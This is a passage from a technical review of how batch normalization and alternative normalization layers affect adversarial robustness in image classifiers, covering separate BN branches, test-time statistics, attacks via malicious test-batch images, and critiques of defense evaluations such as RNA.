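Separating either the statistics or the scale and shift parameters raised robust accuracy by about three points. Separating both added another 0.2 to 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of about half a point on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that separating both works best, but the safer conclusion is that separating either one is enough here.

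Separate statistics had an effect in this case, even though the stored means and variances of the two sets looked very similar. In the network with shared parameters, switching only the statistics from the simple set to the complex set lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 78.7% and robust accuracy from 56.9% to 45.4%. Changes in color and contrast probably shift the averages inside a network more than a small adversarial perturbation does, so the argument about separate domains may apply better to augmentation than to attacks.

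Sharing BN layers could also cause a collapse similar to the one in mixed training. In an 18-layer network trained on one simple and three complex versions of each image, robust accuracy was 4.2% with shared BN layers and 51.7% with separate ones. When Addepalli and colleagues added a loss term that rewards similar outputs for different versions of an image, robust accuracy rose to 43.6% with shared layers but barely changed with separate ones (51.8%).

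The collapse can therefore occur even when clean and adversarial images share the same BN layers and the same task. Here it happened between two kinds of augmentation, even though the loss included a TRADES penalty for differing predictions on an image and its attacked version. Training used two-step attacks, which make collapse more likely, so the effect may be smaller with stronger attacks.

### How much robustness can BN layers carry?

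In separate BN, clean and adversarial images share all the filters, and only the BN layers differ. To see how much those layers can do, Xie and Yuille froze the filters of a trained 152-layer ImageNet network and retrained only its BN layers on the other kind of image. They did this with a network trained on clean images and with one trained on adversarial images.

They took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained its BN layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, about six points below standard training, so filters learned from adversarial images can classify clean images fairly well. When they retrained the BN layers of a standard network on adversarial images, its accuracy under 2,000-step PGD was 0%, which means its filters did not support any robustness. Training the filters on both kinds of image, with separate BN layers for each,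 gave higher clean accuracy (79.3%, using the clean BN layers) than retraining the BN layers afterwards.

Walter and colleagues had more success in the second direction. They took a 20-layer residual network with standard training on CIFAR-10 and retrained parts of it on adversarial images at a budget of 8. The BN parameters made up 0.15% of the network's parameters. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates, which were measured with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

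| What training on adversarial images changed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard network) | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| BN statistics | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| BN scales and shifts | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| BN statistics, scales and shifts | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| The same, plus the first and last layers | 73.1% | 31.8% |
| All weights, from scratch | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Updating the statistics alone did not improve robustness, which agrees with the other evidence that statistics from adversarial images do not make a network robust. Retraining the scales and shifts while keeping the old statistics produced a little robustness but ruined clean accuracy. Changing both gave 29.5% robust accuracy, about 70% of what full adversarial training achieved.

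The poor result with frozen statistics probably comes from the training process, because suitable scales and shifts can make up for any fixed mean and variance. When the scales and shifts in early layers change during training, the values that reach later layers drift away from the frozen statistics. The later layers then have to correct this drift as well as learn to resist attacks. If BN keeps updating its statistics, it removes most of the drift automatically.

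To check that the original filters mattered, Walter and colleagues also trained only the BN layers of a network whose filters had random weights. With standard training, this network reached 53.9% clean accuracy, so random filters are somewhat useful on clean images. With adversarial training, it reached 56.7% clean accuracy but only 2.0% under attack. Also training the first and last layers did not help. The moderate robustness in the main experiment therefore depended on features that standard training had learned, including fragile ones.

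Walter and colleagues suggest that the retrained BN layers switch off some of the fragile features. They found that the deployed multiplier $a$, which combines the scale with the stored variance, was on average 0.177 lower than in the original network. A multiplier near zero switches a channel off, so this evidence is suggestive. It is not conclusive, because a lower average could also mean that some multipliers became negative, which reverses a channel instead of removing it. Counting the multipliers close to zero would be a better test.

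The contrast with Xie and Yuille's 0% has no settled explanation. They used a budget twice as large, a harder dataset and a much deeper network. Their attack aimed at one wrong class, which should have made it easier to resist, so the targeting does not explain their lower figure. The larger budget is a likely reason, since fewer existing features would survive it, but neither group varied the budget enough to show this.

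Zeise and Vlaar study how to train the BN layers themselves. They apply adversarial training or pretraining to only part of a network, compare ways of optimizing its BN layers, and examine how these interact with other design choices. Vlaar writes in a summary of the project that they were partly motivated by earlier evidence that layers play different roles in adversarial training. Some researchers had suggested that early layers matter most for robustness, and others had found that later layers are more prone to overfitting, so a single training method may not suit every layer.

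## Which statistics and which branch to use at test time

A deployed network has to normalize every image without information about whether an attacker has altered it. With ordinary BN, it can use the running statistics from training or compute new ones from the images it receives. A network with separate BN also needs a rule for choosing between its clean and adversarial layers, which researchers often call branches.

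### Stored statistics or those of the test batch

In the earlier example, one channel held the values 0, 0, 4, 4 for clean images and 2, 2, 10, 10 for adversarial ones. After standard training, the running statistics come from clean images, so the stored mean and standard deviation are both 2.

| Values | Normalized with stored clean statistics | Normalized with their own statistics |
|---|---|---|
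| Clean: 0, 0, 4, 4 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Adversarial: 2, 2, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

Training fitted the later layers to values near −1 and 1, so a value of 4 may produce a wrong answer. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, argue that this mismatch is how BN makes networks vulnerable. To test this, they replaced the running statistics in trained networks with the mean and variance of the attacked test batch of 128 images, without any retraining.

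| Data and budget | Clean, running statistics | Clean, batch statistics | PGD, running statistics | PGD, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 51/255 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 7.7% | 69.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 15/255 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 1.5% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5/255 | 92.1% | 87.2% | 23.1% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 5/255 | 68.9% | 58.7% | 7.3% | 18.5% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 62.7% | 63.5% | 4.4% | 19.0% |

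Accuracy under PGD rose on every dataset, and Awais and colleagues conclude that using batch statistics removes BN's vulnerability. However, they do not make clear whether they computed the PGD gradients with running statistics or batch statistics. If they used running statistics, the attack was built for a slightly different network from the one being tested, and some of the adversarial examples would have failed for that reason alone.

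Two other results suggest that outdated statistics are not the main problem. On CIFAR-10, the same researchers' network without normalization had 29.0% accuracy under PGD, and a version with Fixup had 39.0%. Neither network has statistics that could be outdated, yet BN with batch statistics was more accurate than both. Walter and colleagues updated only the statistics of a standard network on adversarial images and found no gain in robustness, though they used larger perturbations, up to 8/255.

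Also, batch statistics can help only if the attacker alters most of the batch. Suppose a batch holds 127 clean images and one adversarial image, with values like those in the example. The batch mean is then 2.03 and the standard deviation 2.05, so the adversarial values become about −0.02 and 3.88, almost the same as with stored statistics. Another problem is that accuracy can fall toward zero when the statistics are computed from very few test images, as Awais and colleagues found.

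### RobustNorm

Awais and colleagues therefore designed a new layer, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range instead of the standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{(x_{\max}-x_{\min})^{p}} .$$

They set $p$ to 0.2 because training converged fastest there. They reasoned that dividing by the range would shrink the outliers an attack produces. One version takes both the mean and the range from the test batch. Another takes only the range from the batch, uses the stored mean, and works better when the batch is small.

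On CIFAR-10, a 38-layer residual network had 20.8% accuracy under PGD with BN and 72.3% with RobustNorm. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network went from 4.4% with BN to 20.5% with RobustNorm, while its clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.6%. But the BN networks in these comparisons used running statistics. BN with batch statistics reached 19.0% on ImageNet, so RobustNorm's formula added little there.

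RobustNorm also does not give clean and adversarial values the same spread, as the explanation requires. In the example, it turns the clean values into −1.52 and 1.52 and the adversarial ones into −2.64 and 2.64. The means now agree, but the adversarial values are still 1.74 times as widely spread. Something other than corrected statistics probably contributes to the CIFAR-10 result. Gradient masking is a candidate because all the attacks in the study followed gradients, and the same 38-layer network had only 29.2% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

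### Attackers who know about the adaptation

A defense that changes the network's computation at test time is hard to evaluate, because attacks designed for fixed networks may fail against it even if the network is no safer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine such defenses, giving the attacker full knowledge of each one. Some cleaned up the input before classifying it, and others adjusted the network's parameters or internal values. All nine had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported, and for four the drop was more than half.

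The fairest comparison is with the same network without the defense. Four of the defenses made an already robust network less robust. The others helped little for the extra computation they required, and one took 518 times as long to classify an image.

This error arises easily, as in the evaluation of SODEF, a defense that adds a layer based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network. The network alone had 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. When the evaluators built AutoAttack images on that network and tested SODEF on them, accuracy appeared to rise to 60.9%. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so most of these images were clean. When they instead used a version of PGD that kept raising the loss and always returned a perturbed image, accuracy was 52.2%, lower than without SODEF.

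Croce and colleagues recommend transferring attacks from the fixed network, using attacks that don't need gradients, attacking the complete defense, and designing an attack for its particular weaknesses. None of the nine defenses replaced BN statistics with those of the test batch, so these results do not directly refute Awais and colleagues. But they show why an attack on a defense that uses batch statistics should compute gradients through the mean and variance.

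### The Adaptive Batch Normalization Network

Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, take the statistics from a second network. Their method, ABNN, sends each input through two networks at once. The target network does the classifying. The substitute network, which they trained on a different and larger dataset and then froze, supplies the mean and standard deviation. After each block of the target network, an adaptive layer computes

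$$z' = \gamma_s\left[\sigma_s\,\frac{z-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}+\mu_s\right]+\beta_s .$$

Here $z$ is a value in the target network, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the target's statistics, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the substitute's. A learned encoder calculates the scale $\gamma_s$ and shift $\beta_s$ from the substitute's internal values. If an attack produces 2, 2, 10, 10 in the target while the substitute still has a mean and standard deviation of 2, the part in square brackets gives 0, 0, 4, 4, which are the clean images' values before any normalization.

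Lo and Patel trained both networks on clean data only. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Data and attack | No defense | Adversarial training | ABNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 93.4 / 0.0 | 83.3 / 51.6 | 87.5 / 31.5 |
| Video clips, PGD at 1/255 | 93.0 / 0.0 | 62.0 / 58.6 | 68.3 / 43.4 |
| Video clips, adversarial sticker | 93.0 / 7.0 | 62.0 / 13.6 | 68.3 / 24.4 |

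The sticker attack changes a rectangle covering 10% of the frame. ABNN did better against it than adversarial training, but the adversarial training used only PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, ABNN took about a quarter as much computation as adversarial training.

The attacker in these tests knew about both networks and computed gradients through the whole system, which makes the tests stronger than ones that transfer an attack. However, PGD took only five steps, and Lo and Patel report no results for AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. High confidence alone can mask gradients even in a differentiable network, which undercuts their argument that ABNN cannot mask gradients because every part of it is differentiable.

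They also expect the substitute's statistics to stay fairly clean because the attacker concentrates on the target network. But the substitute is an ordinary network with no defense of its own, so an attacker who knows the design could deliberately disturb it too. It is also unclear whether the gain comes from the statistics, because the encoder passes information from a network trained on ImageNet into the classifier, which might help even if the statistics did not.

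### Malicious images in the test batch

When a network uses batch statistics at test time, its prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch, which creates a risk that does not exist with stored statistics. People accept this dependence because recomputing the statistics usually raises accuracy when test images differ from the training data, for example because of snow or blur. Recomputing them is the simplest form of test-time adaptation, and more elaborate forms also adjust the scale and shift parameters.

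Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed how an attacker can exploit BN statistics computed from the test batch. Suppose one channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 across a batch of 200 clean images, so BN turns the value 4 into 1. The attacker replaces ten of the images with malicious ones whose values in that channel are all 22. The mean rises to 3 and the standard deviation to 4.77, so BN now turns a value of 4 in an unmodified image into 0.21 instead of 1.

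To find the most damaging images, the attacker chooses a victim image $x_v$ and a wrong label $\tilde y$, then solves

$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\;\ell\big(f(x_v;\,\mu(X),\sigma(X)),\,\tilde y\big),$$

where $X$ is the whole batch and $X_{\text{mal}}$ is the malicious part of it. The method is PGD, with two changes. The gradient passes through the batch statistics, and only the malicious images change. Wu and colleagues did not limit these changes in their main tests, because the victim image itself stays exactly as its owner submitted it.

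The table shows how often the network assigned the attacker's chosen label to the victim image. The test images came from corrupted versions of each dataset, in batches of 200.

| Data | 5 malicious | 10 malicious | 20 malicious | 40 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 25.9% | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 46.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 80.8% | 99.5% | 100% | – |

Methods that also updated the network's parameters were only slightly safer. With ten malicious images on ImageNet, the attack succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against each of the six methods tested. When the attack instead targeted all the other images in the batch, twenty malicious images raised the error rate on those images from 47.8% to 79.0%. Even when the malicious images had to stay within 8/255 of ordinary ones, an attack on a single chosen image succeeded almost every time with 32 of them.

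The attacker in these experiments knew the network's weights and could see every image in the batch, which would be difficult to arrange in practice. *MedBN* (2024) describes the same weakness: the network adapts to the test images before it classifies them, and some of those images may be malicious. The paper proposes a form of test-time adaptation designed to withstand malicious images.

Wu and colleagues tried mixing the two kinds of statistics, using

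$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_{\text{run}}+(1-\tau)\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+(1-\tau)\sigma^2_{\text{batch}} .$$

With τ = 0.6, the unattacked value in the example becomes 0.47, closer to its proper value of 1. (One sentence in the paper reverses the meaning of τ, but the reported results fit the formula.) On ImageNet, this mixture cut the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious images to about 20% in an adversarially trained network, with little loss of accuracy on damaged images. Using only stored statistics in the last few BN layers helped further. Attacks with more malicious images could still succeed, and the only way to remove this route of attack is to use stored statistics alone in every BN layer.

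### Using running statistics late in training

Another way to avoid a mismatch is to change the training instead of the deployed network. Xie and Yuille compared batch and running statistics in an ImageNet network after pure adversarial training. The means agreed, but in some channels the batch variance still differed from the running variance. Training had therefore fitted the weights to normalization with batch statistics, while the deployed network used running statistics.

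For the last 10 of 110 training epochs, Xie and Yuille had BN use running statistics, as it does at test time. This switch required no extra computation and raised accuracy under 2,000-step PGD from 39.2% to 42.2%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (62.3% before, 62.1% after). With separate BN, robust accuracy rose from 38.3% to 39.9%. The switch helped by 1.3 to 3.3 points in all twelve combinations of three training methods and four training-attack strengths.

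These gains are much smaller than those of Awais and colleagues, but they were measured under a long attack on the network as deployed, and each prediction remains independent of other users' images. Matching the two stages may not fully explain the gains. The switch also removes the random variation between batches from the last epochs, which could help the weights converge.

The same choice arises when generating attacks during training. If BN uses batch statistics while PGD runs, perturbing one image also changes how the others are normalized, and the attack targets a different network from the one that will be deployed. If BN uses running statistics, PGD attacks the deployed form of the network, but the weight update that follows may normalize the same images differently. Mao and colleagues avoided such inconsistencies in certified training by using one set of clean batch statistics throughout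 each training step.

### Choosing or blending branches

With separate BN, the choice of branch matters because the clean branch has almost no robustness and the adversarial branch is much less accurate on clean images.

Gated BN would choose the branch automatically, using a small extra network that estimates which branch suits each image. But an attacker who knows about the gate can attack it too. If a perturbation makes the gate select the clean branch, it then only has to fool a network with almost no robustness.

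Wang and colleagues instead ran each image through both branches and averaged the output scores:

$$z = (1-\gamma)\,z_{\text{clean}}+\gamma\,z_{\text{adv}} .$$

Setting γ to 0 uses only the clean branch, and setting it to 1 uses only the adversarial one. The blend that roughly matched NoFrost's robustness in the earlier comparison used γ = 0.9, and its clean accuracy was 12.6 points lower than the clean branch's. Wang and colleagues also tried averaging the outputs of the two BN sets inside the network, at every layer or at a random selection of layers, but averaging the final scores gave the best trade-off.

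A simple case suggests why the adversarial branch needs so much weight. Suppose the clean branch scores a wrong class 10 points above the correct one on an attacked image, while the adversarial branch scores the correct class 2 points higher. If γ is the adversarial branch's weight, the average is correct only when 2γ is greater than 10(1 − γ), so γ must be above 0.83. At that weight, the adversarial branch also outweighs the clean branch on ordinary images with the same margins where the clean branch is right. Blending therefore lets the user choose a compromise, but it applies the same weight to every image, whether or not the image has been attacked. It also doubles the computation.

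### Adversarial model soups

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* blends the parameters instead of the outputs, so each image passes through the network only once. The method is called an adversarial model soup. If $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ are the small groups of parameters reserved for clean and adversarial images, the deployed network uses

$$\phi = \beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}} ,$$

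where β is the weight on the clean parameters. All other parameters stay the same. The main experiments used the vision transformer with two classification tokens, so the soup averages just 768 pairs of numbers.

Averaging works here because the two versions of the network share nearly all their weights. When the researchers averaged all the weights of two separately trained transformers, one with standard training and the other with pure adversarial training, the resulting network was useless at most mixing ratios.

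| Weight on clean parameters (β) | Clean accuracy, two-token soup | Clean accuracy, separately trained networks | Robust accuracy, separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25% | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| 0.1 | 78.63% | 28.72% | 8.56% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 83.69% | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 83.76% | 82.64% | 0.00% |

The two-token soup had 52.19% robust accuracy at β = 0, and raising β gradually lowered robust accuracy and increased clean accuracy. The best compromises gave more weight to the adversarial token. Averaging the two versions' output probabilities gave a somewhat better trade-off than the soup, but required twice the computation, as in Wang and colleagues' method.

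An intermediate blend can also improve accuracy on unusual images that have no adversarial perturbation. On a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, accuracy was 55.6% at β = 0.5, compared with 54.4% for the clean token alone. Averaged over eight variants of ImageNet, however, the best blend beat the clean token by only 0.05 percentage points (61.23% against 61.18%).

Soups worked about equally well when *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* duplicated the scales and shifts of the transformer's normalization layers. In a BN network, the stored statistics have to fit the parameters, so after blending the parameters, the user would probably have to recompute the statistics by passing training images through the new network.

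### Keeping only the adversarial branch

AR-AT, a method from Waseda and colleagues, avoids the choice of branch at test time. During training, it sends adversarial images through the main BN layers and clean images through an auxiliary set, which is then discarded. The deployed network uses the main layers for every image. AdvProp does the opposite and keeps the branch trained on clean images.

Keeping the adversarial branch normally means accepting lower clean accuracy. AR-AT tries to reduce this drop in accuracy by pulling the internal representation of an attacked image, $z'$, toward that of its clean version, $z$. An ordinary distance penalty would move both representations, and moving the clean one toward a corrupted one can harm classification. When Waseda and colleagues used such a penalty, its gradient opposed that of the classification loss for more than 40% of the network's parameters.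 They therefore use a stop-gradient, which treats $z$ as a constant in the penalty so that only $z'$ moves.

Their tests on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network show that the two changes work best together. The perturbation budget is 8.

| Stop-gradient | Separate BN | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| yes | no | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| no | yes | 84.35% | 47.96% |
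| yes | yes | 85.51% | 49.30% |

The full method applies the penalty at several layers, adds a small network that predicts $z$ from $z'$, and adjusts the balance between clean and adversarial losses automatically. It reached 87.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% under AutoAttack, about five and three points higher than the adversarial branch of the comparable separate-BN network in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. The training settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single branch can lose less clean accuracy than earlier results implied.

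Testing with the discarded auxiliary layers instead of the main layers raised clean accuracy by about five points, to 92.8%, but lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.1% to 2.0%.

Most of AR-AT's advantage over other defenses is in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the 18-layer network had 67.5% clean accuracy, compared with 54.7% for TRADES, while accuracy under AutoAttack was about the same (23.4% and 23.6%). In a larger network on CIFAR-10, AR-AT was 6.6 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images but a point less robust. Averaging the weights during training raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.8% to 54.0% and lowered its clean accuracy by less than a point. Waseda and colleagues also tested AR-AT on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it reached 88.7% clean accuracy and 59.3% under AutoAttack. They did not report results for the full ImageNet, on which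 Xie and Yuille first described the problem.

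## Do layer and group normalization avoid the problem?

Layer, group and instance normalization compute the mean and variance separately for each image, so a network that uses them needs no choice of statistics or branch at test time. For the same reason, clean and adversarial images in the same training batch can't affect each other's statistics. If shared batch statistics were the whole problem with mixed adversarial training, replacing BN with one of these layers should fix it.

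The results only partly support the idea that layer and group normalization avoid the problem. One network with group normalization stayed robust after mixed training, but others with group or layer normalization lost nearly all their robustness. In pure adversarial training, networks with batch normalization were more robust than otherwise identical networks with any of the three per-image normalization layers.

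The earlier example suggests why normalizing each image separately might not fully solve the problem. Suppose the values 0, 0, 4, 4 come from one clean image and 2, 2, 10, 10 from one adversarial image. Instance normalization turns both into −1, −1, 1, 1 and then applies the same learned scale and shift to both. Batch normalization has the same effect here if it uses separate statistics for clean and adversarial images but shares the scale and shift. On CIFAR-10, using separate statistics with shared parameters restored most of the lost robustness at a budget of 8 but less than half at a budget of 16.

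### Two conflicting results on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille replaced every BN layer in their 152-layer network with group normalization and repeated the mixed training. Accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD was 39.0%, compared with 20.9% for the BN network. It had been 39.5% after 500 steps, so a longer attack would probably have changed little. Clean accuracy was 67.5%. The BN network with pure adversarial training was about as robust (39.2%) but had a clean accuracy of only 62.3%. They did not try group normalization with pure adversarial training, so the higher clean accuracy could come from group normalization or from the clean images in the mixed training.

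*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* reports that two 50-layer networks, one with group normalization and one with layer normalization, ended mixed training with almost no robustness, just like the network with shared batch normalization. Both networks' robust accuracy also fluctuated during training.

The later paper attributes the disagreement to the type of attack. Xie and Yuille's attack was targeted at one randomly chosen wrong class, which for a photograph of a terrier might be "teapot". The later paper used an untargeted attack, which could cause any misclassification, such as labeling the terrier as another breed of dog. It argues that this stronger attack revealed a failure that the targeted one had hidden. But the two experiments also differ in several other ways.

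| | Xie and Yuille | *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 152 layers | 50 layers |
| Per-image layers tested | group | group and layer |
| Budget | 16 | 4 |
| Training attack | targeted, 30 steps | untargeted, 2 steps |
| Test attack | targeted, 2,000 steps | untargeted, 40 steps |
| Length of training | 110 epochs | 300 epochs |

The targeted test exposed the BN network's vulnerability, but the network with group normalization passed. If targeting hid some vulnerability, it must have hidden much more in the group normalization network than in the BN network.

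The number of steps in the training attack is at least as likely an explanation. When Xie and Yuille shortened it from 30 steps to 5, their mixed BN network lost all its robustness. They trained the group-normalized network only with 30 steps, so it might have failed in the same way with fewer.

The smaller budget cannot explain the collapse, because smaller perturbations should be easier to resist. The two papers also disagree about BN. Xie and Yuille found that mixed training with ordinary BN gave a robust network at a budget of 8, while the later paper found a collapse at a budget of 4. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the attacks or the training settings, not from group normalization itself.

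The same paper plots the main patterns in the first-layer filters of a vision transformer, which uses layer normalization. Some patterns were degenerate in the network that shared all its parameters between clean and adversarial images, and in two networks that had separate classification tokens but trained against single-step attacks. Catastrophic overfitting occurs when a network learns to defeat only the weak attack used in training. The resemblance suggests that the shared network failed in this way too, although it had no batch statistics to corrupt.

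Per-image normalization therefore does not guarantee robustness after mixed training, though it may be enough if the training attack is strong. To settle this, someone would have to train group-normalized networks against attacks of different lengths and test each network with both targeted and untargeted attacks.

### Instance normalization in mixed training

Wang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison while developing NoFrost, their method without normalization layers. They applied mixed training to 26-layer networks on ImageNet, using a 10-step untargeted attack with a budget of 8.

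| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| BN | 52.65% | 10.55% |
| Instance normalization | 56.78% | 11.06% |
| NoFrost | 70.13% | 12.24% |

Wang and colleagues take the improvement over BN as evidence that mixed statistics cause harm. In their mixed training, instance normalization was 4.1 points more accurate than BN on clean images, even though it was 4.8 points less accurate in Wu and He's ImageNet comparison under standard training. So BN evidently had some handicap in mixed training that instance normalization avoided.

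Instance normalization closed less than a quarter of the gap in clean accuracy between BN and NoFrost. The rest of the gap does not measure how much normalization lowers accuracy, because NoFrost changes more than the normalization layers.

The half-point gain in robustness under PGD means little, because it could easily disappear or reverse under a stronger attack. The BN network's accuracy was only 3.8% under the fast version of AutoAttack, so PGD had missed many adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues do not report an AutoAttack result for the network with instance normalization.

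### Swapping the layer in pure adversarial training

Pure adversarial training uses no clean images, so mixing clean and adversarial images can't explain any difference that remains between the layers. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense* (2022), trained the same two residual networks with five kinds of normalization. They used 10-step PGD with a budget of 8. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

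| Data and network | Batch | Batch group | Group | Layer | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 47.7 | 77.3 / 46.1 | 76.7 / 41.8 | 79.8 / 41.5 | 77.1 / 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 85.3 / 52.2 | 83.7 / 51.4 | 83.5 / 48.0 | 83.2 / 46.4 | 84.1 / 46.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.8 / 24.5 | 53.2 / 23.3 | 51.0 / 21.0 | 48.8 / 20.0 | 52.9 / 19.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 60.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 26.9 | 59.1 / 25.8 | 57.1 / 25.7 | 56.7 / 24.3 |

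BN had the highest clean and robust accuracy in every row. Under AutoAttack, it led the three per-image layers by 2.6 to 9.4 points. Gradient masking does not explain the ranking. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 3.8 to 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, whether the network used BN or a per-image layer.

Batch group normalization came second under AutoAttack in every row, 1.1 to 4.3 points ahead of group normalization. Like group normalization, it averages over groups of channels, but it also averages over the images in the batch and uses running statistics at test time. Averaging over a batch therefore seems to help in pure adversarial training.

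One possible reason is that when a layer normalizes each image separately, an attack on the image also shifts the layer's mean and variance, which changes how it rescales every other value in the group. But the layers also behave differently during training, and batch averaging may simply make training more stable, as Sridhar and colleagues argue for BN.

This comparison is cleaner than most because it changes only the normalization layer. Its main weakness is that all the networks used the same learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. Researchers had developed such settings on networks with BN, and the other layers might do better with different ones. The comparison also leaves out networks without normalization, so it shows how the layers rank but not whether any of them is better than no normalization.

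### Random Normalization Aggregation

Dong and colleagues ran these comparisons to support a defense that combines several kinds of normalization. They had noticed that attacks transfer poorly between networks with different normalization layers. Their adversarially trained networks were about 50% accurate against attacks built on the same network, but usually about 70% accurate against attacks built on a network with a different kind of normalization. For example, the network with layer normalization was 71.3% accurate on images built to fool the BN network.

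Their method, Random Normalization Aggregation (RNA), uses this weakness in the attacks. It replaces each BN layer with a set of alternatives, usually BN and instance normalization, while the filters stay the same. Every time an image passes through the network, each layer picks one of its alternatives at random. Dong and colleagues call a full sequence of choices a path. Their ResNet-18 has 20 normalization layers with two options each, which gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, paths. Each training step works as follows:

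1. Pick a random path and use PGD to build adversarial images against it.
2. Pick a second random path.
3. Pass the adversarial images through the second path and update the weights to label them correctly.

An attacker who knows all the weights still can't predict which path the network will use next, so an attack built on one path has to transfer to another.

To explain why transfer is poor, Dong and colleagues compare how gradients pass back through each kind of layer. Let $g$ be the gradient that arrives from the later layers, $\hat Y$ the normalized values in a group, and $G$ the number of values in it. For a per-image layer with scale γ and standard deviation σ, the squared length of the gradient that comes out is

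$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2-\frac{\langle 1,g\rangle^2}{G}-\frac{\langle g,\hat Y\rangle^2}{G}\right).$$

For a deployed BN layer, the gradient has only the first term inside the brackets. For a per-image layer, the second term removes the part of the gradient that would raise or lower all the values together, and the third removes the part that would stretch them. Neither change can affect the loss, because the layer undoes both.

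For example, if the normalized values are −1, −1, 1, 1, the gradient is 1, 1, 1, 3, and γ and σ both equal 1, the BN layer passes back a gradient with a squared length of 12. The per-image layer subtracts 36/4 = 9 and 4/4 = 1 from that squared length, which leaves 2.

Dong and colleagues then prove an upper limit on how often attacks transfer between two networks. The limit falls if the gradients are smaller, change more slowly or point in less similar directions. The formula uses the larger of the two networks' gradients, so pairing BN with instance normalization, whose gradients are smaller, cannot lower the limit through gradient size. Any advantage of such a pair has to come from the directions. The proof also assumes that the two networks have the same weights and receive the same gradient from later layers, which would not hold exactly in a trained network.

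Their measurements support the claim about gradient directions. Gradients were much more similar between BN and batch group normalization than between BN and instance normalization. Combining dissimilar normalization layers also gave better results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Normalization | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| BN, no random choice | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Random choice of group or layer | 46.7% | 48.0% |
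| Random choice of layer or BN | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| Random choice of instance or BN | 60.7% | 65.6% |

The last version also raised clean accuracy from 81.8% to 84.3%. On CIFAR-100, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.5% to 42.1%. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network with RNA had 54.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4.

### Did the attacks allow for the randomness?

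The AutoAttack results for RNA are suspect. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, so accuracy should be lower under it. It was lower for every network with one fixed kind of normalization, but higher for every version of RNA. AutoAttack probably counts an image as a success as soon as one random path misclassifies it, and another path then classifies the same image correctly.

The study found a similar pattern with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that takes an image across the decision boundary, with no fixed limit on its size. DeepFool cut the BN network's accuracy to 0.35% but left RNA with 76.7%. An image that has barely crossed the boundary for one path can easily be on the correct side for another, so the result does not show that RNA withstands larger perturbations.

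A suitable attack looks for a perturbation that works on most paths. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes the standard technique, expectation over transformation, which attacks the average behavior of a random network. If $f_p$ is the network using path $p$, the attacker can use

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\ell(f_p(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_p\big[\nabla_x\,\ell(f_p(x),y)\big].$$

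This means computing the gradient on several random paths at every PGD step and averaging the results. Dong and colleagues mention the technique in their review of earlier work but report no test that uses it. When they increased their ordinary attack from 10 steps to 100, accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 59.9%. More steps on the wrong paths would not help an attacker much, so the small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

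The paper's supplement adds two checks, but neither fills the gap. Dong and colleagues repeated the PGD test ten times and got accuracies between 59.2% and 60.7%, so random variation hardly affects the average. They also tried an attack that stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. RNA's accuracy rose to 78.6% under this attack, which they describe as relatively weak.

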